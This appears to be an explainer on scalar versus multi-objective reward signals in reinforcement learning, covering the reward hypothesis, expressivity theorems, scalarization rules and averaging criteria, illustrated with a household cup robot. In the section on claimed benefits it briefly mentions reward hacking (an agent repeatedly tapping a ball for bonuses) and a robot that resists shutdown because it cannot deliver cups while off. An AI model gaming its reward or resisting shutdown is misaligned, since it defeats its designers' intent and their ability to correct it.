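# Scalar and multidimensional reward signals: what each can teach an agent to value

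## What is a reward signal, and where is it reduced to one number?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a chess program, a robot or a language model, learns from the consequences of its actions. After the agent acts, it receives a reward that measures how good the result was. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. In most systems the reward is a single number, or scalar, even when the task has several goals. Engineers who want a robot to be both quick and careful usually have to decide how many seconds a broken vase is worth and build that trade-off into the reward.

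Some researchers think that reducing all feedback to one number limits what an agent can learn to value. They propose agents that learn from several rewards at once, or agents whose reward depends on internal needs such as energy, as an animal's seems to. Others answer that one well-chosen number is enough. The two camps sometimes argue about different things, because nearly every system combines its rewards into one number at some point, and where it does so matters a lot.

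### States, actions, rewards and values

Suppose a household robot carries cups from the living room to the kitchen, and its owners want it to be fast, safe around the vase and the dog, and sparing with its battery. The robot's state at any moment includes where it stands, what it holds, and how much charge it has left. It takes an action, such as rolling forward or turning, and is then in a new state. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the agent's task as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

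Suppose the robot gets −1 for every step and +10 when the cup arrives. A four-step trip through the hallway then brings rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 9. The sum of these is the return. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9 the trip has a return of about 3.85, where a plain sum would give 6. The choice of γ also changes behaviour, as Murphy shows with a toy corridor that has one reward at the far end. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so an agent more than one step away has no reason to move towards the goal. At γ = 1 a detour doesn't lower the return, since the agent still gets there eventually. At γ = 0.9 the shortest path gives the highest return.

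Most of the robot's reward comes at the end of the trip, so it needs some way to judge the steps before that. A value function supplies one: it gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its policy. ("Value" here is a forecast of reward and has nothing to do with moral values.) The agent can learn the function by correcting one forecast with the next:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

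Here s is the old state, s′ the new one, and η a small learning rate. Suppose the robot's forecast for the hallway door is 2. It takes one step, receives a reward of −1, and reaches a spot with a forecast of 5. The better estimate for the door is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so with η = 0.1 the forecast moves from 2 to 2.15. The Q function is similar, but stores a forecast for each action in each state, so the robot can take the action with the highest one. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when it turned out better than the policy's average. The difference is called the action's advantage.

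All of this depends on comparing policies. With one number per outcome, any two policies are either equal or one is better, so "improve the policy" has a clear meaning.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, turned this convenience into a claim about goals in general. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of one number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) trace the statement to 2004 and explain why it matters. If intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy held, and achieving any goal means maximizing reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

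Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, and Skalse and Abate reject it in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Bowling and colleagues set out the exact conditions under which it holds. Even the slides for Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, are guarded about whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal: "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible."

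Bowling and colleagues also note that the hypothesis does not distinguish between an agent's own goals and those a designer wants it to pursue. The cup robot has the second kind. Its owners have preferences about vases and dogs before the robot has learned anything, and somebody has to translate those preferences into a reward signal.

### Several numbers and a rule for combining them

A reward can also be a vector, which gives the agent a list of numbers after each action, one for each objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a vector reward as a function from a state, an action and the next state to d numbers, where d is at least two. Returns and value functions are then vectors too.

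Let the robot have two routes. The hallway takes four steps and passes the vase, which the robot has a 10% chance of breaking. The dining room takes eight steps and is clear. Each step costs 1 on speed and 0.5 on energy, and a broken vase costs 30 on safety, so the hallway's expected safety cost is 3. Leaving out discounting, and the delivery reward that both routes share, gives these returns:

| Route | Speed | Safety | Energy | Plain sum | Sum with safety tripled |
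|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | −4 | −3 | −2 | −9 | −15 |
| Dining room | −8 | 0 | −4 | −12 | −12 |

The hallway is better on speed and energy and the dining room is better on safety, so the lists alone don't determine which is better overall. To rank them, somebody has to add a scalarization, a rule that turns each list into one number. The usual rule is linear, which means multiplying each entry by a weight and adding the results. The hallway ranks first with equal weights, but tripling the weight on safety puts the dining room ahead.

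A designer can apply a weighted sum to each reward as it arrives or to the totals at the end and get the same answer. This isn't true of other rules. If the owners will tolerate one bump per trip but not two, no reward for a single bump can express that without a memory of earlier ones. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore insist that a non-linear rule must be applied to the accumulated returns and not to each step's reward. With such a rule, the system has to keep its numbers separate for longer.

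### Four places where the numbers can merge

The reward can first be reduced to one number when engineers design it. Hayes and colleagues describe the normal routine, in which engineers assign rewards and penalties to events, train the agent, look at what it does, and change the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. They object to this "semi-blind manual process" partly because an engineer who sets the penalty for breaking a vase has made a choice that belonged to the owners. The process can also lead to worse performance. They compare two studies of how to engage a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. The earlier study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several ways of combining them and found some better policies.

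The merging at this stage need not follow a fixed formula. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want agents to learn from measurements of the world, such as heart rate, exam results or energy use. They concede that optimizing any one of these seems unlikely to produce an AI that users can steer. They propose a neural network that takes in the measurements and the user's goal and outputs a reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might be a function of heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user's later feedback would adjust the network. This is far more flexible than a hand-written sum, but the learning agent still receives one number.

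Often no sensor measures what people care about, so designers train a reward model, a network that predicts human (or AI) judgements. The judge can then be the one who combines several considerations into a single preference. Suppose an owner watches two recordings, a fast trip that brushes the dog and a slow one that does not, and prefers the slow one. The label records which trip the owner preferred, but not that the owner also liked the speed, or how close the choice was. Asking about speed and safety separately would keep that information. Vamplew and colleagues describe a similar approach to language-model training, in which researchers built separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness. The system then combined the three models' scores into one number using a weighted sum.

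That next step is the learning update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for language models, has the model produce a group of answers to the same question. It scores each answer, then subtracts the group's average score and divides by the spread of the scores to get that answer's advantage. When there are several rewards, the standard approach is to add them up before this normalization, according to *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, worked through a small case with two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards. In the robot's terms, suppose one trip is neither fast nor safe. If the other trip is fast only, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other trip is both fast and safe, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same, so passing both tests is reinforced no more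 strongly than passing one. *BalCapRL* (2026) contains a general proof that adding rewards before normalizing maps many different reward lists to the same update.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to normalize each reward separately and then add the results. The trip that passes both tests then gets 1.41 instead of 0.71. The rewards are still merged into one number, only slightly later, and another of their examples shows why this matters. Of three attempts, two pass only the first test and one passes only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO can't distinguish them and the agent learns nothing. Liu and colleagues' method also produces a final signal of zero here if the rewards have equal weights, although they count this as a case it rescues. The separate advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on one reward and exactly the opposite on the other, so they cancel when added.

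The last place where reward can be reduced to one number is the choice of action. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, describes agents that learn a separate value for each objective and combine them only when they act. The cup robot would have three forecasts for "enter the hallway" and three for "go round by the dining room". It can take only one route, so it has to rank them, but it doesn't have to add the forecasts together. It could compare the routes on safety alone and consider speed only if they tie.

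A reader commenting on the same essay objects that an agent maximizing some function of the list is doing ordinary single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. The objection has force when the function is fixed, but the commenter notes that people can still inspect the list and can change the function while the agent is running. Hayes and colleagues illustrate inspection with a robot that has smashed a vase. The owners of a scalar agent might learn that swerving would have lowered the expected return by 3.451. The owners of a vector agent might learn that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%, and they could then argue about whether the estimate or the priorities were wrong. If owners later get a puppy, they can triple the weight on safety, and a robot that has stored the table above can switch routes at once, while one that has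 stored only −9 and −12 has to learn again.

"Scalar" and "multidimensional" describe stages of a system better than they describe whole systems. A robot can have three sensors and three reward models but sum the rewards for a single update, so that its value function represents only the total. Another robot can learn three separate value functions and combine them only when it chooses an action.

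### Reward, internal state and what the agent ends up pursuing

A different confusion concerns what the reward is. Three things in the cup robot are easy to mix up.

The reward is a training signal, whereas the battery level is part of the robot's internal state. A reading of 35% is neither good nor bad by itself. Designers can choose a set point, say 80%, call the distance from it a drive, and compute a reward from changes in the drive. Textbooks differ on where the reward is computed. Sutton and Barto's slides place the computation in the agent's environment, because the agent cannot change it at will. In Murphy's diagram, the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with its goal. These views are compatible if "environment" means everything the learning algorithm does not control, which can include a gauge inside the robot. Several internal variables can also feed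 a single scalar reward, so a robot can have many needs without having many rewards.

The trained robot's goal is a third thing. Suppose the robot trained in a house where only the kitchen had a tiled floor. It might have learned to take cups to the kitchen or to take cups to tiles, and both would have earned the same reward. The difference would show in a house with a tiled bathroom. If the designers switched off the reward signal after training, the robot would keep pursuing whatever goal it had learned. In a set of slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes one account of how the reward signal relates to the goal, in which reward signals are evidence about a more basic quantity that a mind represents as its target.

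### Three claimed benefits

Supporters of vector rewards and internal drives hope for three improvements. One is robustness, meaning that the agent does not collect high reward in ways its designers never intended. Such failures are called reward hacking. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball might learn to tap it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

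Another is corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, new goals and shutdown. The last is value fidelity, how closely the agent's behaviour follows the values it was meant to learn, including how it trades them off. An agent can have one of these without the others. A robot that balances speed against safety exactly as its owners would might still resist being switched off, because it can't deliver cups while it is off.

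## Which goals can a single reward number not express?

*Reward is Enough* (David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, 2021) argues that intelligence and its associated abilities can all arise from maximizing a scalar reward. Other researchers study agents with several objectives or an aversion to risk, but the paper treats these as special cases of the general problem of maximizing the cumulative total of one number. It argues that a method for the general problem also solves the special cases, while a method built for one special case rarely works elsewhere.

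Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reversed this argument in *Scalar reward is not enough*. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one, but not vice versa. They agreed that a scalar reward could be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or imitate others, but doubted that it was enough for the full range of human language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone today without losing their trust in the long run.

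Vector rewards are more general than scalar rewards only if they can express some goals that a single number can't. Otherwise, Silver's side is right that the scalar problem is the general one. Silver and his co-authors gave three examples of what a scalar reward can represent: weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. Researchers have since proved that weighted combinations pose no problem, but that the other two can require a reward that depends on the past.

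### Five conditions for a scalar reward

Most of these theorems concern Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend only on the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions a person's preferences must meet for a Markov reward to reproduce them. The person compares both histories (sequences of observations and actions) and gambles between histories, such as a 90% chance of a clean trip and a 10% chance of a broken vase.

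Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility in the 1940s. Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence requires that a branch shared by two gambles not affect which one is preferred. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

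Anyone who meets these four conditions has a utility function, which gives each history a number so that ranking gambles by their average number matches that person's preferences. Designers can turn this function into a scalar reward by rewarding the agent after each step with the amount by which that step changed the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened, so in general it isn't a Markov reward.

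Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes the dependence on the past. Put the same step t in front of two histories, A and B. The strength of the preference between them may shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, but may not change in any other way:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

They proved that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

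u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The theorem holds in both directions, so under Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal, any goal that a Markov scalar reward cannot express violates at least one of the five conditions.

The owners who will tolerate one bump per trip but not two violate the fifth condition. At the start of a trip, one bump is as good to them as none, so the difference in utility is zero. After one bump, the difference between a second bump and no second bump is large, and multiplying zero by any factor γ can't produce it.

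Some philosophers also question the completeness condition, because they doubt that people can always compare values such as justice and mercy. Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate the theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't help designers who have to infer the goal from inconsistent choices.

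### Budgets and strict priorities

A common kind of goal has one reward to maximize and a limit on another. Bowling and colleagues used such a goal to show how independence and continuity can fail. In the cup robot's terms, suppose the owners want as many cups delivered as possible, provided that the battery does not lose charge on average. The robot has three plans:

| Plan | Cups delivered | Change in charge |
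|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 0 |
| Fast | 6 | −2 |
| Recharge | 0 | +4 |

Steady is better than Fast, because Fast breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides between each of these and Recharge. On average, Steady-or-Recharge delivers 1 cup and gains 2 units of charge, while Fast-or-Recharge delivers 3 cups and gains 1 unit. Both gambles stay within the limit, so the second is better because it delivers more cups. Adding the same branch to both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

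Continuity fails with the same three plans. Steady is best, Recharge is next and Fast is worst. Any gamble between Steady and Fast loses charge on average, even if the chance of Fast is one in a million, so it ranks below Recharge. If the chance of Fast is zero, the plan is Steady, which ranks above Recharge, so no probability of Fast makes the gamble and Recharge equally good.

The reversal looks odd for a single robot, because if the coin lands on Fast, the battery drains, and the charge the robot might have gained is no use to it. But a company running a thousand robots from one power supply may care about this average. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained goals don't always fit their notion of a goal, though a critic could equally conclude that the notion is too narrow.

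Preferences that violate only continuity still have an orderly structure. In the 1950s, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three classical conditions always correspond to a list of utilities in lexicographic order. Options are compared on the first utility, and each later one counts only when all the earlier ones tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extended this result to agents that act over many steps. The paper also identified a simple condition that calls for two numbers, which is that some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. The first number then tracks safety and the second tracks everything else.

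In one example, an agent has four steps and can go left or right. From one starting point, going left is safer but going right brings more reward, so the agent goes left. From another, both directions are equally dangerous, so it goes right for the greater reward. It needs to know both the danger and the expected reward to make these choices.

Hausner's theorem also limits the case for vectors. Someone who accepts completeness, transitivity and independence needs either one number or several numbers ranked in strict order of priority. Every other way of combining objectives, including the battery limit, violates one of those conditions.

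### Music in exactly one room

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who divides an agent's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and then looks for a Markov reward that makes the acceptable ones best. Their central example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

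Suppose the cup robot moves back and forth between the living room and the kitchen, and can play music or stay silent in each. The owners want music in exactly one room and don't mind which. Let L₁ be the discounted total of the robot's living-room rewards if it plays music there, and L₀ the total if it stays silent. K₁ and K₀ are the corresponding totals for the kitchen. The two acceptable policies have returns of L₁ + K₀ and L₀ + K₁, and the two unacceptable ones have returns of L₁ + K₁ and L₀ + K₀. Both pairs of returns have the same sum.

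If both acceptable policies are optimal, with a return of m, then the returns of the two unacceptable policies must also add up to 2m. Neither can exceed m, so both equal m, and playing music in both rooms or in neither is optimal too. Requiring only that each acceptable policy have a higher return than each unacceptable one doesn't help, because the acceptable pair would then have the larger total, and the two totals must be equal. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the connections between the states doesn't help either. The same problem arises for a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way.

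Abel and colleagues also tested how often no suitable reward exists. In small environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what people want from a robot, so the experiment shows only that the failures aren't confined to contrived examples. A designer who fully knows the environment can check a particular case with their algorithm, which either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two houses without any single reward working in both.

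Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solved the two-state problem with two rewards. In the robot's terms, silence earns (0, 0) and music earns (1, −1). A policy is acceptable if its first return is at least 2 and its second is at least −8. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the living room, the returns are:

| Music in | First return | Second return | Meets both bounds? |
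|---|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 0 | 0 | No |
| Living room only | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Kitchen only | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Both rooms | 10 | −10 | No |

The second reward is the first with its sign reversed, so it gives the robot no new information. The requirement for a moderate amount of music comes from the bounds together. A single reward would work as well if the owners accepted any return between 2 and 8 instead of asking for the highest. Miura's example therefore supports changing the rule for judging returns more than it supports adding a second reward.

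Miura also proved that some set of rewards with lower bounds can separate any acceptable deterministic policies (ones that never choose at random) from any unacceptable ones. The only condition is that no acceptable policy takes the same actions in the same states exactly as often as an unacceptable one. The designer needs at most one reward for each unacceptable policy.

This method can fail when policies are random. A robot that tosses a fair coin in each room to decide whether to play music has an average first return of 5 and meets both bounds, but half the time it plays music in both rooms or in neither. Adding more rewards would not exclude this policy, because it takes each action in each room exactly as often as the two acceptable policies do on average. It therefore meets any lower bounds that they both meet.

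### Putting all policies in order

An acceptable set does not show which failures are worse than others. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore set a stricter test, in which the reward must put all policies in the right order. Their reason is that training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

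A scalar Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several returns only if the ranking orders them by a weighted sum of those returns. The proof uses the fact that every expected return is a sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps discounted, times the reward for doing so. The scalar return and the separate returns are therefore all linear in those frequencies. If the separate returns determine the scalar one, it has to be a weighted sum of them.

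A strict priority for safety fails this test. The hallway gave the cup robot returns of −4 on speed and −3 on safety, and the dining room gave −8 and 0. A slower robot that takes twelve steps through the dining room gets −12 and 0. Another robot normally goes through the dining room at full speed but takes the hallway with probability p, so its returns are −8 + 4p on speed and −3p on safety. If safety comes first, the slower robot ranks higher for any p above zero. A weighted sum gives the same ranking only if safety has more than (4 + 4p)/(3p) times the weight of speed. This threshold is about 135 when p is 1% and about 1,335 when p is 0.1%, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

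A different problem prevents a single reward number from expressing worst-case goals, which rank policies by their lowest return. Suppose three policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) on two objectives. The third is best, because its lowest return is 5. No weighted sum can rank it first, because the second objective would need the larger weight for it to beat the first policy, and the first objective would need the larger weight for it to beat the second.

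Threshold goals count how many returns reach their targets. If the target for safety is −1, returns of 0 and −0.9 are equally good, while −3 is worse. A weighted sum either scores the first two differently or ignores safety. Skalse and Abate list a few exceptions to these results, but in most of them the goal is trivial. For example, if every policy meets every target, the thresholds make no difference.

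### Risk, and the ability to go back

Most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, even though the gamble pays more on average. Economists model this caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the amount of money increases. A designer might try to make an agent similarly cautious by changing its rewards so that the new return is, for example, the logarithm of the old one.

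Skalse and Abate proved that no new Markov reward can express caution about the return from an existing one when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. Any new reward that ranks all conceivable trajectories in the same order as the old one can change the return only by a scale factor and an added constant. Caution often depends on how much reward the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward cannot take into account. Some environments are exceptions, such as those where only one route leads to each state, so the current state reveals the whole past. But the designer would have to know the environment in detail to use these exceptions.

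Bowling and colleagues give a small example in which the best choice depends on an earlier reward. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its designers penalize variance in the total heavily enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A policy that ignores the first reward can't keep the total constant.

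Skalse and Abate also describe modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do, not only what it does. One example is "You should always be able to return to the start." The robot need not go back to its charger, but it must not go through a door that locks behind it. In any one house, a designer could list the places with no way back and penalize each. That list would be wrong in another house, and no ordinary reward expresses the instruction in every house.

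Vamplew and colleagues write that explicitly multi-objective methods can optimize any desired measure of utility. Modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do, are an exception because a list of ordinary rewards still depends only on what the agent does. Skalse and Abate suggest having the agent learn a separate value function for getting back to the start. The main reward then takes that function's estimate as an input, so the agent gets little reward for entering places from which it can't return.

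### Objectives with different discount rates

A single discount factor lets a scalar reward trade the present against the future. The trouble begins when the objectives have different ones. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that either works or plays at each step. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, since its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives the value of each plan:

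| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It keeps postponing work and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proved that this is a general problem. Suppose that each objective and the combined goal satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that the combined goal is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values. Suppose also that today's best plan must still be best tomorrow. If the weights are fixed, the combined goal must then have the same discount factor as every objective, which is impossible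 if the objectives have different discount factors. A household robot that serves two people, one more patient than the other, would face this problem.

The agent can solve this problem by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor after each step. If both weights start at 1, then after one round of play they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. It still maximizes one number, but it also has to remember each objective's current weight.

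Under this solution, the agent's priorities at the first step determine its behaviour for ever. Pitis therefore suggests letting their influence fade over time. In one example, the agent's tastes gradually shift towards playing every ten steps. If the influence of its original priorities fades at a moderate rate, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then starts playing every ten steps. Judged by those original priorities, this plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for the best possible plan.

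### How far the limits reach

The results are much weaker for a designer who cares only about the final policy. Skalse and Abate note that a scalar Markov reward can make any deterministic policy optimal, provided the policy depends only on the current state. The designer gives 0 for the action the policy would take in each state and −1 for any other. This works even if the policy came from a lexicographic or worst-case goal. But a designer who can write such a reward already knows the right action in every state, so the agent has nothing left to learn. The method also fails for policies that need to be random. For example, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" the only optimal policy.

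Memory removes several of the other limits. If the robot's state includes whether it has already bumped into something, a penalty for the second bump becomes an ordinary Markov reward. Memory can fix failures of the temporal condition but not of independence or continuity, because when either of those fails, no utility function over whole histories exists to base a reward on.

| Goal | Condition it breaks | Is memory enough? |
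|---|---|---|
| At most one bump per trip | Temporal | Yes |
| Music in exactly one room | Temporal | Yes |
| Work and play with different discount factors | Temporal | Yes |
| Strict priority for safety | Continuity | No |
| No loss of charge on average | Independence and continuity | No |
| Highest possible worst average | Independence | No |

The last row depends on the word "average". If the owners care about the worse of two scores on each trip, a scalar reward with memory works, because the robot can keep both totals and receive the lower one at the end. It fails only if they care about the lower of two averages over many trips.

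An agent can't practically remember everything, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. A reward machine is a more compact form of memory, a small set of internal states that records progress through a task and determines the next reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) includes a mining task in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for bringing gold to market and 1.1 for platinum, but nothing if it does the steps in the wrong order or walks into a trap. The machine only has to track which steps are complete. An office task in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) similarly gives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for three errands done in a set order. Ordinary reward machines can output only fixed numbers, so the 2025 paper extends them to noisy rewards.

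Other recent work changes how an agent judges its return. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the symbols of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different sets of numbers can express the same preferences. So the goals a reward can express depend partly on the rule that connects the numbers to preferences. Abel and Ho suspect that researchers have explored only a few of the possible rules. They point to Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), whose agent keeps a running total and can aim to keep its return within a range. The music robot's band from 2 to 8 is a goal of this kind.

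A very large weight is a simpler substitute for a strict priority. Suppose that two policies' safety returns are either equal or at least 0.01 apart, and that their speed returns never differ by more than 10. With a weight of more than 1,000 on safety, the smallest gain in safety outweighs the largest loss of speed, so the weighted sum makes the same choices as the strict priority. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough weight always exists for them. No fixed weight is enough when policies can take a risk with any probability, however small, as in the slow robot example.

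The designer also needs to know the smallest difference in safety and the largest difference in speed before choosing the weight. Learning becomes harder because an error of 0.01 in the robot's safety forecast now outweighs any difference in speed. A true lexicographic agent has a similar problem, since even the smallest error in the forecast for its highest-priority goal can determine its choice.

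It isn't clear that many people want a strict priority. If every trip carries some risk to the vase, a robot that always puts the vase's safety first will never leave its charger. An owner who would accept a one-in-a-billion risk to the vase for a cup of tea has some level of risk at which the tea stops being worth it, and a finite weight can represent that level.

Designers can also specify an agent's objective in many ways besides one or several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of these formats, including reward-based ones, by the policy rankings each can express. Reward machines, temporal logic formulas and long-run average rewards can each express some task that the other two cannot. A few very general formats can express everything the others can, but Subramani and colleagues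 suspect that no current method can optimize them in general.

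## How does an agent learn from several rewards at once?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning changes an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning in two places. The agent keeps a separate forecast of return for each objective, and it needs a rule for choosing between actions whose forecasts are lists of numbers. After each step it updates every forecast:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + η[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a*) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

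Here i is the objective, and a* is the action the rule selects in the next state. All the forecasts have to use the same a*. Otherwise the cup robot's speed forecast could be for a trip through the hallway and its safety forecast for one through the dining room, and no actual trip would match both.

The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose a cleaning robot has one hour a day for two rooms. It can spend the hour in the kitchen, spend it in the living room, or split it and lose some time moving its equipment:

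| Plan | Kitchen | Living room |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If the robot must pick one plan and stick to it, choosing a different plan always makes one of the rooms dirtier. All three plans are therefore on the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

### Plans that a weighted sum never picks

If the kitchen has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the living room has a weight of 1 − w, plan A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C always scores 4. At least one of the weights is 0.5 or more, so either A or B scores at least 5 and beats C. A compromise of (6, 6) would win at equal weights. On a graph, (6, 6) lies above the straight line between A and B, while C, at (4, 4), lies below it. Researchers call a front with such a dip concave, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects the plans in the dip.

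The Chebyshev rule can choose plan C. It starts from an ideal point, the best score on each objective, which here is (10, 10). It multiplies each plan's shortfall from that point on each objective by the objective's weight, then picks the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With a weight of one half on each objective, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, so the robot chooses C.

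In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested the weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule on a standard task in which a submarine looks for treasure. Deeper treasures are worth more but take longer to reach, and the ten best trade-offs form a concave front. With 11 different weight settings, the weighted sum found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the farthest. The Chebyshev rule found three trade-offs. Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of undominated return vectors for each action instead of a single forecast, found nine. It also settled after about 60,000 steps, while the other two took about 150,000.

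Much of the difference does not show up in hypervolume, the usual measure of success in this field. Hypervolume is the size of the region between the outcomes an algorithm has found and a poor reference point. The two extreme treasures alone gave 97% of the full front's hypervolume because one of them was so valuable.

The Chebyshev rule doesn't always beat the weighted sum. In a second task, an agent walked through four rooms and collected three kinds of objects. Over 64 weight settings, the weighted sum ended with 12 trade-offs and a hypervolume of 71, while the Chebyshev rule ended with nine trade-offs and a hypervolume of 49. Shah and Jeewa couldn't use Pareto Q-learning there, because its tables become too large when there are many states and actions.

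### Judging averages or single episodes

Suppose the owners care only about the dirtier room. Plans A and B then score 0, and C scores 4. The robot could also toss a coin each morning to choose between A and B. Over many days, each room would average 5, but on any one day, one of the rooms would get no cleaning.

The best plan therefore depends on whether the owners apply their rule before or after averaging over episodes. Let G be the list of returns from one episode, E the average over episodes, and u the utility function, the rule that turns a list into a number. Under scalarized expected returns (SER), the agent averages first and maximizes u(E[G]). Under expected scalarized returns (ESR), it scores each episode first and maximizes E[u(G)].

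| Plan | Average return | Worst room, SER | Worst room, ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

SER suits a company that processes thousands of video-editing jobs and cares about average speed and power use, while ESR suits a patient who will go through a treatment only once. Hayes and colleagues note that SER is the more common criterion in multi-objective reinforcement learning and ESR the more common one in game theory. The two always agree with a weighted sum, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages, but they can disagree sharply with other rules. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy has average returns 50% higher than another's on both objectives, yet scores zero in every episode.

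A designer can also apply the utility function to each step's reward and add up the results. This suits a car's collisions, because the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact and several light bumps shouldn't count the same as one serious crash.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares all three approaches on a problem with one reward per person. Each day, a scheduler assigns three employees to three tasks of different toxicity. More skilled employees absorb less from the same task. The scheduler should keep each person's dose below roughly 25 units a day and 400 a month. If the most skilled employee always does the most toxic task and the least skilled does the mildest, the daily doses are about 17.5, 10 and 8. Everyone is within the daily limit, but the most skilled employee exceeds the monthly limit, absorbing about 525 units.

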